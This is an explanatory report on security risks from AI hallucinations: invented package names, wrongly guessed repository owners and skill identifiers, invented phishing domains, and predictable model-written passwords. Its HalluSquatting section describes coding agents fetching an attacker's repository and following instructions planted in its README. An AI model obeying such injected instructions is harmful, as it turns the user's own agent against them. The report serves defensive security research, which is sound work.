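He also ran an accidental experiment. On 29 April he privately sent his list of the names that all five models invent to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, so that they could act before he published anything. The next day he mistakenly put the full list in his public code repository. He noticed on 23 July and deleted the folder in August, but the list stayed in the repository's history until November, and a copy that a stranger made in July is still online. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more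 often than the others.

Churilov wrote down the groups and the main test before he checked any registry, which prevents a researcher from picking whichever comparison gives the most striking result. He kept the plan on his own computer, so we have only his word for its date, and he has published a log of 20 later changes and notes. He compared the published group, the 104 names that all five models invent, with names that exactly four models invent, which are about as popular but had never been published. He kept only names that could be matched by length and by how often they came up. Somebody had registered 2 of the 101 names in the unpublished group and none of the 87 in the published group.

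Without the matching, the published names were registered at almost the same rate as the others (1 of 104, compared with 24 of 2,178). Half of the 24 registrations came within 89 days.

The main test found no effect of publication, but it could easily have missed one because registrations were rare and the groups were small. If publishing a name doubled its chance of registration from 1% to 2%, a group of 87 published names would still have no registrations about 17% of the time. By Churilov's calculation, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

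He also reports that the data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. A rise within that limit, from 1% to 3.5%, would still more than triple the rate.

Few attackers may have seen the list, since the only signs of interest Churilov could find were 20 downloads of an archived copy and the stranger's duplicate. PyPI's security team had also told him that its rules left only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on the original list open to registration. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone widely circulated a list of usable names.

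### Who registered the names, and why

Only one of the 25 registered names is known to have been used to publish malware. Somebody registered it on npm after the models had invented it, and npm has since removed the package. Another 22 belong to ordinary-looking packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect. Of the remaining two, one is an empty package whose publisher says it reserves the name, and the other, which had appeared in an earlier version of his paper, contains no code.

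Churilov does not infer anyone's intentions from these registrations. Researchers and defenders register names to keep them from attackers, as Lanyado and Eriksen did. Other registrations may be coincidences, because a plausible name for a model to invent is also a plausible name for a programmer to give a new project. Estimating how many of the 25 are coincidences would require a comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had invented, which the experiment didn't include. The 1% is best read as an upper limit on how often attackers registered invented names during those six months.

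The single malicious package is the clearest evidence so far because it is the only case where the order of events is on record. The models produced the name in April, and the malware appeared later. It is not known whether the attacker got the name from a model or whether anyone installed the package because a model suggested it.

Models also suggest names that attackers used in the past. Churilov found at least 23 of these, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, which he counted separately from the 25 new registrations. A public database of software vulnerabilities lists all 23 as malicious packages, and the registries had removed the malware before his tests. A programmer who installs one of the 13 npm names now gets a harmless placeholder.

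When a name invented by a model matches a malicious package, the attacker may not have predicted the model's output. Attackers have long chosen names that resemble popular packages, and models tend to invent names that do too, so some would match even if no attacker had ever queried a model. The malicious name may also have been in the model's training data, perhaps in an article warning against it. Whatever the cause, removing a malicious package doesn't stop models from recommending it.

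### Rare so far, or cheap enough to work once

On this evidence, slopsquatting has been rare. People registered about one in ninety of the names that five widely used models invented, and one of those packages is known to have been malicious. No published case identifies a victim who lost something by installing a package whose name demonstrably came from a model. Attackers may not need models to choose names. Whoever was behind the August campaign published hundreds of packages with names made by joining words, and PhantomRaven got its downloads with names that a person could have worked out from ESLint's naming rules.

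One reason to worry more is that finding and registering these names costs little. Churilov estimates that his whole set of almost 200,000 answers cost about $1,160, and the 39,969 from DeepSeek cost $11. Registering a name is free. Downloads also vary widely, from two a day to more than 300. A low average rate is not very reassuring, because one popular name could matter more than a thousand obscure ones.

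Successful attacks may also be hard to recognise. When a registry removes malware, it records what the code did, but it usually cannot tell whether the people who installed it typed the name themselves or got it from a chatbot. Some slopsquatting could therefore be reported as ordinary malware, and some of what companies call slopsquatting is probably an older kind of attack.

Researchers have documented only rare registrations of invented package names up to late 2026, but how many people try to install such names is a separate question. Comparing the registries' logs of failed lookups with the names that models invent could give a rough idea of the demand. Churilov used only public records, which show a name's history only after somebody registers it.

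## Agents that fetch repositories and skills under wrong names

Programmers share most open-source code on the website GitHub, which stores each project's files in a repository. To clone a repository, or copy it to a computer, a person needs its full address, which is the owner's account name followed by the repository's name. People tend to remember only the repository's name. If they ask a coding agent to clone a tool they have just read about, the agent has to work out who owns it, and it may guess.

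In July 2026, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Intuit reported how often models guess the wrong names for popular new projects. In an attack they call HalluSquatting, somebody registers those wrong names and waits for agents to fetch them, according to SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*.

The team also tested agent skills, the instruction files through which react-codeshift spread. A skill is usually a folder that may also hold scripts for the agent to run (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*). People publish and download skills on hubs, which work much like package registries. One hub, SkillsMP, lists more than four million skill files.

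### Why new projects get the wrong owner

A model can name a repository's owner from memory only if it learned the address in training, and a project that became popular last month won't be in its training data. A clone command doesn't work without an owner, so the model writes an account name that looks right.

The researchers asked two versions each of Gemini, GPT and Claude for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models answered without web search. Ten of the repositories were popular projects from 2025, and five dated from before 2019. The researchers looked up each address on GitHub. When an answer contained several addresses, they counted only the first, which they thought a user would be most likely to run.

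The models got the owner wrong 92.4% of the time for the new projects and 0.9% of the time for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a new project with a model, the model never named the right owner in 100 tries.

The old repositories were also among the best known on GitHub, so this comparison does not separate the effect of age from that of fame. Models may do almost as badly on an obscure project from 2015 as on a new project, although few people would ask for the old one.

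Newer models have probably learned who owns these ten projects, but they won't know the owners of projects that became popular after their own training data ends.

### How many wrong names an attacker could use

Many of the wrong addresses would be useless to an attacker. Models often named a real account unrelated to the project. An attacker can't publish under somebody else's account, so the command fails or downloads the wrong code. Other answers contained only a placeholder, such as "username".

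In 27% of the 6,000 answers about new projects, the model named an account that nobody had registered. The rate ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects. The 27% rate is a better measure of exposure than the 92.4% average error rate, which also counts mistakes that an attacker could not have used. That average is higher than the study's headline figure for cloning, "up to 85%", so the headline figure isn't the maximum for the whole study.

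An attacker also needs the model to repeat the same wrong name. In 12 of the 60 pairings, a single address made up at least 90% of the model's answers. The researchers treat this as a sign that one registration could catch most requests. But three of those 12 addresses were correct, and two others were in Anthropic's GitHub account, where outsiders can't publish. At the other extreme, one model gave 91 different addresses for a single project.

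The models had few wrong names in common. Their answers contained 1,616 different addresses, and only 18 of those open to registration came from two or more models. But for two of the ten projects, all six models produced the same unregistered address, which made up about a third of their combined answers. Churilov found a similar concentration among invented package names.

### Agents that look up the address, and agents that guess

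People usually make these requests inside an application that can search the web, and results there varied widely. The team gave Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, 500 requests to clone the new projects. It searched the web for only about 15% of them. It produced no usable address in 43% of its attempts, and 82% of the addresses it did produce were wrong. Overall, it went to a wrong address in about 47% of attempts and to an unregistered one in 26%. The 26% is almost the same as the rate for the models on their own.

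Cursor, a competing coding agent, did much better with most models. Four models from Google and OpenAI usually searched first, and between 1.5% and 8% of their addresses were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of its runs and got 71.5% of the addresses wrong. In a larger set of 1,381 Cursor runs, the address was wrong 7% of the time after a search and 99% of the time without one.

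The wording of the request mattered mostly because it changed whether the agent searched. When the researchers told Cursor to clone a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time and was wrong in 12% of runs. When they asked it to print the command, it searched 2% of the time and was wrong in 98% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong less often with the second wording (50%) than with the first (79%). So the mistakes carry over between wordings as long as the agent works from memory. None of the nine wordings worked reliably for every model and project. Even the best kind of wording failed about half the time on one project, where searching could not resolve a name clash.

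These rates can change quickly. The team ran Gemini 3 Flash on one project in the January and April 2026 versions of Cursor, with 20 tries per wording. The January version was wrong at least 65% of the time with each of the three wordings. The April version was wrong about 6% of the time when told to clone the project, but 90% of the time when asked to print the command.

### Instructions inside the fetched files

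Installing the wrong package can run an attacker's code. Cloning the wrong repository normally only copies files, but the text in those files can be dangerous when an agent reads it. A model receives its user's request and the files it reads as one stream of tokens, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore write instructions in a README file, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

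Prompt injection usually requires the attacker to deliver malicious text to a particular agent, for example by emailing someone whose assistant reads their inbox. As SecurityWeek points out, HalluSquatting doesn't need such a channel, because the agent fetches the text itself. In a chat, a person sees the suggested name and decides whether to run the command, but an agent can pick the wrong address, download the files and follow the instructions in them before anyone has looked.

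The researchers tested this chain with one popular project on six coding assistants: Cursor's editor and command-line versions, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, Copilot Chat and Cline. In 20 tries each, the assistants fetched the researchers' copy instead of the real project between 20% and 65% of the time. Some then read the README without being asked, while others read it only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project. No assistant refused the planted instructions because of their content, even when they were crudely addressed to AI agents.

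Agents would probably fetch an attacker's copy of an average project less often than they fetched this one. When the team queried the six models directly about this project, four of them gave the same unregistered address between 76% and 87% of the time.

### Skills

Skills are in some ways an easier target, because an agent is supposed to follow whatever a skill tells it to do. The researchers studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer, and ClawHub, its official hub, which had more than 56,000 skills. Each skill has a display name for people and a separate identifier for the install command. Users normally ask for a skill by its display name, and the agent has to work out the identifier. Agents sometimes dropped a word, and sometimes built an identifier from a display name that looked nothing like the real identifier.

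With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 attempts (91%). The team ran these attempts by hand, ten for each of 14 skills. Ten of the skills failed every time, and the study's "up to 100%" for skills refers to these.

The researchers measured the 91% rate on seven ClawHub skills whose names contained a word that agents tended to drop, and seven whose display names differed from their identifiers. They did not test a random sample, so the rate for an ordinary ClawHub skill could be far lower.

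At least one of the 14 was very popular, though. It checks whether other skills are safe and was the second most downloaded on ClawHub, with 212,000 installs. The team asked OpenClaw to install it 40 times, ten with each of four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the attempts installed the right skill, and 38 chose the same unregistered identifier. The errors also occurred in two other assistants that use ClawHub, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. Across all three assistants and three skills, 85 of 90 attempts went to an unregistered identifier.

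ClawHub's own instructions seem to have caused much of the trouble with this popular skill, whereas with repositories the models were missing information. ClawHub supplies a file that tells agents how to install skills. The researchers gave this file to six chat models and asked what command an assistant should run to install the skill. The same wrong identifier appeared in 48 of 60 answers. After the researchers reworded the file, the number fell to 17. Ten of those came from Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the wrong identifier every time with both versions.

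Searching ClawHub did not always help, because for three skills with Chinese documentation, the real skill was not among the top ten results when the request was in English.

A file on an ordinary website can also mislead an agent. Some sites publish a file called llms.txt to guide language models. In August 2026 researchers reported that such files on 120 domains pointed to names nobody had claimed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. As with react-codeshift, the wrong name is already in a document the agent relies on.

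### What the harmless tests left out

The researchers put only harmless copies online and kept the harmful versions on their own test machines. On GitHub they published a copy of the real project, hid it when they weren't testing and deleted it at the end. On ClawHub they published copies of the real skills under the wrong identifiers, so anyone who installed one by accident still got a working skill, then removed them afterwards. An ethics board approved the plan. SecurityWeek reports that the team notified the affected vendors before publication and withheld details that attackers could reuse directly.

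Because of these precautions, GitHub and ClawHub had nothing malicious to detect, so the study doesn't show whether they would have caught a harmful copy or how quickly. It also measures what agents do when someone asks for a project by its bare name, but not how often people ask that way instead of pasting in the full address, which avoids the problem.

The replies the team published date from February to May 2026, before the study came out. Most of the companies declined to treat the problem as a flaw in their own product. GitHub said people are meant to be able to create repositories under available names. OpenAI and Anthropic said their reward programmes for reporting security flaws exclude this kind of model error. OpenClaw said a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it. Google filed a bug with the team responsible, and Cline said it would consider warnings.

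ClawHub gave the most substantial reply. It agreed that wrong identifiers are a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. But it argued that registering a wrong identifier is not enough for an attack, because ClawHub scans skills automatically and blocks malicious releases.

That protection depends on how accurate the scanners are. Yang and colleagues tested them in November 2026 on more than 1,100 skills already labelled malicious or harmless. The test covered malicious skills in general, not copies of popular ones under wrong names. The best scanner in use at any hub, made by Cisco, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. ClawHub doesn't use Cisco's scanner. It runs three others: its own, one from Nvidia and one from Tencent.

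The Tencent scanner's results depended heavily on which language model it used. On malicious skills collected from real hubs, it scored 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another, on a scale where 1 means it catches every malicious skill and raises no false alarms. Scanners often detected a skill's harmful behaviour but still let the skill through, because they rated the behaviour as too minor to block or dismissed it on review.

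False alarms may be the bigger problem. The Nvidia scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the roughly 84,500 ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues collected its reports. An earlier survey confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, and Yang and colleagues agreed with that label for only 95 of them. Even if malicious skills were ten times as common as the survey found, fewer than one in 25 of the Nvidia scanner's warnings would be about a malicious skill. ClawHub can't remove nearly half of its catalogue, so somebody has to decide which warnings to ignore.

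## Web addresses that models invent for real organisations

Models also invent web addresses. A person who asks a chatbot where to log in to a bank may get an address that looks right but belongs to nobody. An attacker can then register the domain and put a fake login page on it.

The main study of the problem is *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's software looked up the online services of 913 organisations, including banks, shops, government bodies and betting companies, and wrote 685,339 prompts about them. The team gave these prompts to two small, cheap, unnamed models from April and June 2025, at three temperature settings. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses.

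About 37% of the addresses (809,455) did not resolve, so they led nowhere. Security systems had already flagged another 0.61% (13,229) as malicious. Two thirds of the flagged addresses spread malware, and 16% were phishing sites, which trick people into handing over passwords or payment details. These malicious sites already existed, and Unit 42 doesn't trace why the models named them. The addresses may have been in the training data, or once harmless domains may have changed hands.

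### Paths, subdomains and domains

In the address billing.example.com/login, the domain is example.com, "billing" is a subdomain and "/login" is a path. A person or company has to register the domain and can then normally create any subdomain, according to *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how models judge domain names. The domain's owner also decides which pages exist.

If a model invents a page or subdomain on a bank's real site, the customer gets an error message, and an outsider usually can't exploit the mistake. Sites that host other people's pages are an exception, because a stranger can create a page there under the host's domain. If the model invents the domain itself, anyone can buy it.

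Unit 42 classed 49.7% of the unresolved addresses as invented paths, 39.5% as invented subdomains and 10.8% (about 87,630) as invented domains. It doesn't explain why so few were invented domains. The likely reason is that an organisation's main address appears far more often in training text than the addresses of its individual pages, so a model can get the domain right and guess the rest.

A model that gives fewer dead addresses can still give more that an attacker could exploit. The April model's addresses failed 44.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the June model. But the April model mostly invented paths, while 20% of the June model's failures were invented domains. The June model gave roughly 53,000 addresses with invented domains, and the April model gave roughly 34,000.

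### How the study reaches 250,000 domains

The researchers found that about 250,000 of the domains in the models' answers were still unregistered. They reduced every unresolved address to its domain and counted the domains that nobody owned. Many addresses shared a domain, so the total was much smaller than 809,455.

The figure of 250,000 domains doesn't fit the 10.8%. The 87,630 addresses with invented domains can contain at most 87,630 different domains, so at least 160,000 of the 250,000 must come from addresses that Unit 42 classed as having invented paths or subdomains. But Unit 42 describes those paths and subdomains as additions to domains that somebody already owns.

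The researchers probably sorted addresses by their form. An address that starts with "admin." would then count as an invented subdomain even if nobody had registered the domain after it, and two of the study's cases look like this. The large share of invented paths also suggests sorting by form. The lookup that tests whether a site exists uses only the part of the address before the path, so the address of a missing page on a working site would pass.

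If the 250,000 figure is right, at least 31% of the unresolved addresses were on a domain that anyone could buy, about three times the 10.8% figure. Fewer would be useful to an attacker. Unit 42 considers a domain most valuable when both models produce it and when it appears even at the lowest temperature, but it doesn't report how many domains meet either condition.

### Why filters miss a new domain

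Web browsers and company networks block dangerous sites largely by reputation. They compare each address with lists of known bad sites or with a score based on the site's past behaviour. A newly registered malicious domain has no record to check, so it looks the same as a legitimate new site.

A new phishing domain can go undetected for days, whether a person or a language model thought of the name. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, studied 690,502 phishing domains from a 39-month period. For domains that attackers had bought for phishing, the median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days, though some may have been unused for part of that time. The delay varied a lot, and was only 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service.

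A phishing site can cause harm much faster than that. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of how attackers choose where to register domains, found that phishing domains in one sample stayed up for about an hour on average, and that attackers can collect valuable passwords even in a short time.

Unit 42 adds that an attacker who uses an invented address doesn't need to send a phishing email. An email filter can normally inspect the message that carries a link, but here the link appears in an answer from an assistant that the user's employer may have approved.

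### Domains that were on the list first

The researchers monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations. They report that attackers registered some of them between 18 and 51 days after a model first produced them. They describe six cases, with the names partly blacked out.

| Organisation imitated | Time from the model's answer to registration | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
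| National postal service (delivery) | 51 days | Malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | 45 days | Fake login page |
| Competing betting company | 40 days | Near-identical site by the same person or group |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | Somebody had registered the domain again |
| National postal service (online marketplace) | 23 days | Fake shop that stole payment details |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months earlier | Fake login page for company staff |

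The study gives no details of the 18-day case.

In the marketplace case, both models produced addresses on the same domain at every temperature setting on 8 March 2026. On 31 March somebody registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details, bank transfers and identity documents. The researchers noticed the same day. The domain for the fake postal app had appeared in five of the six combinations of model and temperature, and the researchers noticed its registration within hours.

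### Whether the attackers needed a model

Unit 42 argues that the marketplace attacker got the domain from a language model's predictions, as Unit 42 did with its own models. Its evidence is that the attacker used an AI coding assistant, which left a project folder on the server. The records Unit 42 describes show the assistant copying the real shop, writing the server code and building a control system on the messaging app Telegram, but they don't show it suggesting the domain.

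Attackers were choosing names like these long before chatbots. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) found 2.7 million domains that combined one of 268 popular trademarks with extra words or characters. Squatters had added a single term in 40% of them, and they preferred words related to the brand's business. Several domains in the table also combine a brand name with a word such as "login" or "business".

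In the clearest example, the bank in the United Arab Emirates, somebody registered the domain on 1 April 2025, before the June model came out and probably before the April one did. Unit 42 counts this as support for its theory, because people and models had reached the same name independently. The case does show that models can guess what an attacker would choose, but the attacker didn't need either of these models to choose it.

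The same case weakens another of the study's arguments. Unit 42 says the models can't have learned the malicious domains in training, because both models came out before anyone registered the domains. In this case, at least one model came out after the domain was registered. That model probably hadn't seen the name, since training data usually end months before a model's release, but the dates don't prove it. The European bank's domain also had an earlier owner, so the models may have seen it in training text from that time.

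Some matches would be likely by chance. About 66% of the domains that Lim and colleagues studied were bought by attackers for phishing, at a rate of more than 11,000 a month. With that many registrations, any list of 250,000 plausible names for well-known brands would probably include a few of them. As with Churilov's package names, there is no comparison group, such as a list of the same length made by joining the brands' names to common words without a model. Unit 42 also doesn't report how many of its 250,000 domains had been registered for any purpose.

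Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Identify AliExpress Phishing Domains Before Registration*, reports that another company, the security firm EfficientIP, flagged ten domains on 9 June, about three weeks before they went live as entrances to a fake shopping site. These names were of a different kind, each a digit followed by five letters with no brand in it. EfficientIP has not explained how it found them.

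The study's largest gap is that Unit 42 reports no victim who got one of these addresses from a model. The fake sites existed, but their visitors could have come through text messages, adverts or search results. The study is much stronger evidence that models can predict some phishing domains than that models are sending people to them.

### What ordinary users would see

The researchers designed the prompts to make models invent addresses, for instance by exploiting their tendency to accept a false assumption in a question. They also discarded answers in which a model gave no address or admitted that it didn't know, so the 37% is not the chance that a chatbot will give somebody a dead link.

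Counting each different address only once raises the figure further, because a correct login page that a model gives many times then counts as one address.

In a smaller 2025 test, reported in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using the words an ordinary customer might use. The answers contained 97 different domains. The right brand owned 64 of them, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

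Netcraft's 34% is a share of distinct domains, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. Most users may have got the same correct domain. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, gives the figure as a share of the 131 addresses in the answers, as Netcraft itself does in one place.

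Netcraft also found that the AI search engine Perplexity had answered a question about logging in to the American bank Wells Fargo with a fake page at the top of its answer. A scammer had built the page on Google Sites, a free hosting service, so Perplexity hadn't invented the address.

Assistants with web search seem to produce fewer dead links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten such systems cited when answering research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not resolve, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed, since the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy. These rates include missing pages on real sites, so the share of links on domains that an attacker could buy must be lower.

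Smaller organisations may be more exposed. In Netcraft's test, models did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global brands, probably because they had read less about the smaller institutions. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked four models to list 50 domains belonging to each of 36 brands. Several models gave 50 real domains for Amazon and Adobe. For Fastly, an internet infrastructure company with few public domains, only about a third of the domains given were real. Asking for exactly 50 pushes a model to invent domains when a brand has fewer, so these figures don't show how often models do so in ordinary use.

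Unit 42 and Netcraft both sell protection against fake sites, and both articles end by promoting it. That doesn't make their counts wrong, but outsiders can't easily repeat Unit 42's work because it withholds the names of its models and most details of the domains. It has good reason to withhold the domains, but less reason to withhold the model names.

### Using the same predictions for defence

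A bank can ask models about itself before an attacker does. Unit 42's system puts every unregistered domain that a model produces on a watch list. When somebody registers one, the system checks the owner and the site's content, then blocks the domain if it looks malicious or drops it from the list if it looks harmless. This can warn the defender on the first day, when a reputation filter has no data on the domain. It works just as well if the attacker thought of the name without a model.

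It would be simpler for organisations to buy the domains before attackers do, but Netcraft calls that impractical because the possible variations are endless. The 250,000 domains average about 270 per organisation. A large bank could afford that many, though a credit union might not want to pay for them. Other models and other questions would produce more names, so the bank would have to keep buying.

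How much a watch list would catch is harder to estimate, because Unit 42 reports its successes but not how many phishing domains aimed at the same 913 organisations were missing from the list. An attacker who adds a hyphen or picks a different ending may get a domain that is not on the list.

False alarms are a problem too, because companies often register new domains for their own products or to keep them from squatters. Mashood and Nabeel tested whether models could tell which domains a brand owned. From memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 11% of the brands' domains. With web search and access to WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain, it recognised 80% and wrongly accepted only one of the 1,795 domains that belonged to others. The researchers had used much the same records to decide which domains the brands owned, so the test favours that method. Even with these tools,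 the model failed to recognise 295 genuine domains, and a system that blocked every unconfirmed domain would have cut customers off from them.

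## Passwords written by language models

An attacker only has to guess a predictable password, but can use an invented package name or web address only after somebody registers it.

### How a password generator works

A password manager gets its randomness from a cryptographically secure generator. The operating system collects unpredictable physical events, such as the exact timing of hardware signals, and an algorithm stretches them into a long stream of bits. Someone who sees part of the stream can't work out the rest. The password manager uses these bits to pick each character separately, with an equal chance for every character in its alphabet.

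A password generator needs some care to give every character an equal chance. Suppose the alphabet has 70 characters, made up of uppercase and lowercase letters, ten digits and eight symbols. A random byte has 256 possible values, and 70 doesn't divide evenly into 256. If a program assigns the values by cycling through the alphabet, 46 characters get four values each and the other 24 get only three. A careful generator discards any byte that falls among the last 46 values and draws again.

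Knowing the program and the alphabet does not help an attacker guess the password. Each character adds log₂ 70, or about 6.13, bits of entropy, so a 16-character password has about 98 bits.

Training pushes a language model to give high probability to whatever usually comes next, which makes the passwords it writes predictable. They look strong because they resemble strings that people have presented as strong passwords. Models also give predictable answers to simpler requests. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked a model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they ruled out 42, 52% of the answers were 37.

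Some models are less predictable on some tasks. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models came close to an even spread when choosing a four-digit PIN. The language of the request can also matter. When asked for a number between −10 and 10, Kimi K2.5 spread its choices fairly evenly in English but gave the same number every time in Chinese.

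### Fifty requests to each of three models

In early 2026 Irregular sent the same one-line request for a password to three models, 50 times each, always in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 30 different passwords. One appeared 18 times, three appeared twice each, and the other 26 appeared once each.

None of Claude's passwords repeated a character, whereas a random generator choosing 16 characters from a set of 70 would repeat at least one about 84% of the time. Irregular suspects that the model avoids repeats because they look less random.

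GPT-5.2 repeated a whole password only once, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. But 21 of the 50 GPT-5.2 passwords began with the same six characters, and 41 of Gemini's began with the same letter in upper or lower case. Irregular's article describes the Gemini share as "almost half", but its list shows 41. GPT-5.2 usually offered several passwords per answer, and these figures cover only the first.

### Two estimates of the entropy

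Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords one position at a time. Of the 50 passwords, 26 began with the same letter (52%), nine with a second letter (18%), seven with a third (14%), and two with each of four others (4% each). Multiplying each share by its negative base-2 logarithm gives 0.491, 0.445, 0.397 and, for the four rarest letters together, 0.743. The first character therefore has an estimated 2.08 bits of entropy, compared with 6.13 for an even choice among 70 characters.

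Repeating this calculation for all 16 positions and adding the results gives about 27 bits, compared with 98. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack* applies the 2.08 figure to every character, which would give a total of 33 bits, not 27.

The 27-bit estimate treats the positions as independent. A direct estimate from 50 passwords couldn't be that high, since even 50 different ones would give only log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. Adding up the entropy at each position avoids this limit but ignores how much one character reveals about the next. If the first six characters nearly determine the other ten, those ten add very little uncertainty. The sum is therefore an upper bound on the entropy, as long as the character frequencies at each position are accurate.

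Small samples cause an error in the other direction, because a character missing from the 50 passwords is counted as impossible. For this prompt, the first error is probably larger. If 36% of the answers are one fixed password and the average is still 27 bits, the remaining answers must average about 41 bits. If those 32 answers were drawn from 2^41 equally likely passwords, the chance of any match among them would be less than one in a billion, yet there were three matching pairs. A very uneven spread could explain both the matches and the high average, but an average below 27 bits is a simpler explanation.

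For GPT-5.2, Irregular instead used the probabilities that OpenAI's service can return for the five most likely tokens at each step. In these passwords, a token was basically one character. The most likely first character had a probability of 46%, and the estimated entropy for that position was 2.19 bits. Most later characters had less than one bit each, and one near the end had a probability of 99.7%. The total was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random 20-character password.

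This method accounts for the links between characters, because each probability depends on what the model has already written. But it uses only one password, and another answer would have had different characters with different probabilities. It also counts all characters outside the five most likely as one outcome. For the first character, that group had 18.7% of the probability, and spreading it evenly over the other 65 characters would raise the estimate from 2.19 bits to about 3.3. This grouping makes the 20-bit estimate too low.

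The two totals are close, but they come from different models, so neither confirms the other. Irregular also translates 20 bits into about a million guesses, which would be right only if all the passwords were equally likely.

### The most common password

The chance that an attacker's first guess succeeds is easier to measure. Claude gave its most common password in 36% of the answers, so the min-entropy for that prompt is log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. With only 50 requests, the true share could plausibly be from 24% to 50%, which puts the min-entropy between about one and two bits. The password's length and symbols don't protect it from an attacker who already has it on a list.

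The number of different passwords in a sample is a poor substitute for its min-entropy. *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News report on the research, describes another sample of 50 passwords from Claude, with only 23 different ones. That is fewer than in the sample above, but the most common password appeared ten times instead of 18, so the min-entropy is higher, at 2.3 bits.

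The Gemini sample is too small for a precise estimate of min-entropy. If a model repeats no password in 50 tries, its most common password probably makes up less than about 6% of its answers, so its min-entropy is probably above 4 bits, but it could be 5 bits or 50.

### Why strength meters rate these passwords highly

Irregular ran one of Claude's passwords through several strength calculators. KeePass, a popular password manager, estimated its strength at about 100 bits, and zxcvbn, a widely used tool, put the time to crack it at centuries. A checker that Sky News tried estimated that another Claude password would take 129 million trillion years to crack.

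Password strength meters examine one password at a time. They check its length and mix of characters and search for dictionary words and common patterns. Entropy is a property of the process that produced the password, and a meter has no information about that process. If a generator always printed the same 16 random-looking characters, a meter would still give that password its top score.

A password-strength meter could be trained to recognise passwords written by language models. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked passwords and keys, built simple statistical models of which character tends to follow which in passwords from 40 language models. By GitGuardian's measure, a language model's password was on average half as unpredictable to these statistical models as a random string. The statistical models also identified which language model had written a password 55% of the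 time, against 2.5% for random guessing among the 40.

### Later tests give different favourites

GitGuardian had collected 200 passwords from each of those 40 models, which came from 11 developers. Its results support Irregular's general finding, but the details differ for the two models whose figures can be compared.

| | Irregular | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords per model | 50 | 200 |
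| Claude Opus 4.6: share of passwords that are different | 60% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: passwords starting with a lower-case letter | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2: passwords containing one particular six-character string | 42% | 6% |

The first difference is unsurprising, since repeats build up as a sample grows. The others mean the two companies were sampling from different probability distributions. Irregular's most common Claude password starts with a capital letter, so it can't have appeared in GitGuardian's 200. GitGuardian doesn't give its prompt or settings, and either could explain the other differences. Irregular used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own apps, and warned that results might differ elsewhere.

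An attacker who copied the wrong setup would therefore start with the wrong guess. The 36% figure applies to one prompt in one setup, and the share of all Claude passwords that match that string must be much lower. Some fragments do recur across models, though. One four-character string appeared in passwords from four developers' models, in 13% of them on average.

All of the GPT-5 models' passwords in GitGuardian's test were different, but that is weak evidence that they are hard to guess. Meta's Llama 3.3 put the same six characters into 96% of its passwords.

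Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, asked six models for 1,000 random 16-character strings each, with 95 characters allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 of them, Claude Opus 4.6 used 68 and Kimi K2.5 only 29, and none of the six used its characters evenly. A small alphabet alone doesn't make a password weak, because 16 independent, even choices from 29 characters would still give 78 bits of entropy. Repeating the same sequence weakens passwords much more, and Guo and colleagues saw a smaller Qwen model repeatedly start strings with the same eight characters.

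In an audit by Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, 10 of 11 models failed to match any of 15 target distributions when each number came from a separate request. Different people also get their passwords through separate requests. A model that writes 50 passwords in one conversation can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, so a user who tests a chatbot that way may overestimate how secure its passwords are.

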